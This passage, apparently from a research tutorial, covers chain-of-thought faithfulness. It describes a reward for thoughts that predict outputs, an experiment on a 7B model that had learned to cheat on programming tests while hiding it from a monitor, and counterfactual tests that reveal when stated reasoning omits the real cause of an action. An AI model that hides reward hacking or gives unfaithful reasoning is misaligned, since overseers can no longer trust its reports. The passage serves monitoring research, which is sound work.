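Here x is the prompt, z the thought, o the output and |o| its length in tokens. Suppose there are two thoughts and the output is a single token. If the token's probability is 0.9 after its own thought and 0.1 after the other, the reward is log 0.9 − log 0.5 = 0.59. If the probability is 0.9 after both, the reward is 0, because the thought makes no difference. The method also limits how much the output after a given thought may change, which discourages the model from giving words a private meaning.

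One experiment used a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to cheat on programming tests without showing it in its thoughts. Before the new training, a monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating and raised false alarms on 2.9% of honest answers. Afterwards it caught 37.4%, with 3.9% false alarms. The monitor caught only 3.9% of the cheating by a control model that just learned to write thoughts of about the same length, so length explains little of the gain.

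Anwar and colleagues' reward measures whether a thought predicts the output, not whether the thought is true. In the two-box world, "The key is in the right box, so I go right" predicts the action perfectly. A student with no information about where the key is could write this half of the time and the same sentence about the left box otherwise. Its reward for a one-token action would be about 0.69, the highest possible when the two directions are equally common. The reward could therefore strengthen the link between thought and action, but it would have to be combined with a check for invented facts.

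### Tests for one's own student

The most useful tests change the thought and leave everything else alone. Suppose the student begins the two-box world with this thought: "Asking costs 4.5 on average, trying the left box 5 and going right 5.5, so I ask." The researcher should first remove "so I ask". Otherwise, the student can copy the action from the end of the thought, and the test shows only that it follows its own stated decision. Three changes to the rest of the thought are then possible:

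| Test | Change | If the stated costs matter | If they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | remove the costs | the student may choose differently | it asks |
| Swap | insert the costs from a state where moving right is best | it moves right | it asks |
| Edit | replace 4.5 with 6 | it tries the left box | it asks |

Deleting the thought is the least conclusive test, because a student model that can compare the costs without writing them down will still ask. Editing the thought tests a more specific prediction, that the model should take a particular different action.

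Each test also needs a control. Chen and colleagues compared removing the chosen move with removing another move the model had discussed. For a short thought, the control could change a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the colour of the box. If the action changes in 2% of the control cases and 10% of the test cases, the researcher needs about 135 states in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

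A student may sometimes be right to ignore an edited thought. If the prompt gives the price of asking as 1, a thought that puts the total cost of asking at 6 is wrong, and a good student might notice the error. The researcher should therefore also change the task. If the price rises to 2, the average total cost of asking rises from 4.5 to 5.5, while trying the left box still costs 5. A student that compares costs should write the new figures and go left. If it writes the right figures but asks anyway, the figures don't determine its action. If it goes left but still writes that asking costs 4.5, its choice depends on something the thought doesn't mention.

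One test is to change a fact that the student model can't see. If a key is hidden in one of two boxes, moving it to the other box without changing anything the student can see should not change the student's first thought or action. If the student names the correct box more than half of the time over many trials, the prompt is leaking the location, perhaps through the order in which it lists objects. If the student names a box and is right half of the time, it is making up the location. Editing the thought to name the other box then shows whether the made-up location affects the action.

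The same approach can reveal causes that a thought leaves out. In the truck example, a student might learn to load the first-named package first, as the planner does, but write that it chose the package because it was closer. A researcher can test this by placing both packages at the same distance and swapping their names. If the student now loads the other package and still writes that it was closer, the choice depends on the name.

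**Comparing with an action-only student.** A second student, trained on the same sequences without thoughts, shows which decisions don't need them. If both students choose the same action in nearly every state, the thoughts probably add little to the decisions, although two students can also reach the same choice in different ways. The deletion, swap and edit tests are most useful in states where the students disagree, because the thoughts are more likely to matter there. Linear classifiers like those Emami and colleagues trained on a model's internal activations could also test whether the action of the student trained with thoughts is predictable before it writes the first word of its thought.
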